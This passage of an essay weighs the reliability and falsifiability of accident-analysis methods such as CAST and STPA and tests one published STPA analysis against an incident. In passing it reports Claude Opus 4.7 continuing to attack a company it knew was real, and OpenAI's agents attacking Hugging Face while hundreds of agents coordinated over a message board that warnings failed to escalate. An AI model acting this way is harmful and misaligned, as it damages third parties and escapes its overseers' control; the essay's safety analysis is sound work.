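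The participants had an hour for each analysis, and 28 of the 30 had rated their expertise in CAST as low or nonexistent before the training. Experienced analysts with more time would presumably agree more. But a real analyst also has to draw the control structure and find the factors, which gives people more to disagree about. CAST looks back at accidents, whereas STPA looks ahead, but tests of STPA have found similarly weak to moderate reliability, although it turned up more risks than the methods tested alongside it.

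Analysts could agree and all be wrong, so researchers have also compared participants' results with those of experts. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) found that CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet all did moderately well, but none reached a satisfactory standard. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat and Salmon) evaluated a related method for predicting risks. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined results were much better. Some of the risks counted as false alarms were judged credible on review, which shows that experts can miss things too.

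This suggests that a developer should have several people analyse a system separately and then merge their lists. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that merging unreliable analyses adds false alarms along with real findings. False alarms matter a good deal to a factory with a small safety budget, but for a company about to release a model that could do great harm, missing one real hazard is worse than looking into a few dozen false alarms.

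### Whether any accident would fit

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that "flawed process model" is an empty diagnosis, because anyone can apply it to any accident afterwards. In the notation used for the thermostat, suppose a controller took an action *u* that was unsafe in the true state *x*. There is nearly always some other state in which *u* would have been safe. The investigator can choose that state as *x̂*, the state the controller believed in, and conclude that the process model was flawed. For example, if a lander's software cuts the engines in mid-air, the investigator can say it "believed" the lander was on the ground, where cutting them is safe. The investigator could attribute a false belief in the same way to a controller who was reckless, bribed or asleep.

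The recipe fails if the investigator has to produce separate evidence of what the controller believed. For Mars Polar Lander, JPL could point to a stored value in the code. For the Milstar satellite, investigators had memos and emails, and AI developers now publish risk reports. Such evidence can also count against the diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the company it was attacking was real and kept attacking it, so a false belief about its target cannot be the whole explanation.

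A stronger test is to correct the belief and see whether the action changes. Accident investigators can rarely do this, but researchers can put an AI model back into the same situation with accurate information and run it a hundred times. They can't rerun a release committee, but they can look at its next decision. If the committee receives the missing test results and releases a similar model anyway, ignorance probably wasn't why it released the first one.

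STAMP as a whole is harder to refute than any single diagnosis made with it. If the process model was sound, the investigator can examine the control algorithm, the goal or the means of action, and will always find some form of inadequate control. Salmon, Read and colleagues (2020) find in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that methods of this family describe behaviour well, but most cannot predict it. They add that critics challenged the field in 1999 to prove that its methods work, and that two decades later there had been little response.

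The best defence of STPA is that it is a search method, and people should judge it by the hazards it finds in advance. That test is fair only if the analysts recorded a specific list of hazards before the accident, because an entry such as "someone responds too late" will match almost any disaster. A fair test also requires checking how many of the same hazards experienced engineers would have found without STPA.

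Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack provides a rough test of it. One of the unsafe control actions they listed was the safety team shutting down an AI system only after it had done harm. One possible cause they gave was that a warning is delayed or lost on its way to the people who could act on it. This describes fairly well what happened to the staff sightings of the agents' message board, but it is so general that any engineer might have written it. The more surprising part of the incident was that hundreds of agents organised themselves. The published control structure contains only one coding agent and so has no communication link between agents. Nothing in it would have prompted an analyst to ask what happens if agents send each other messages.
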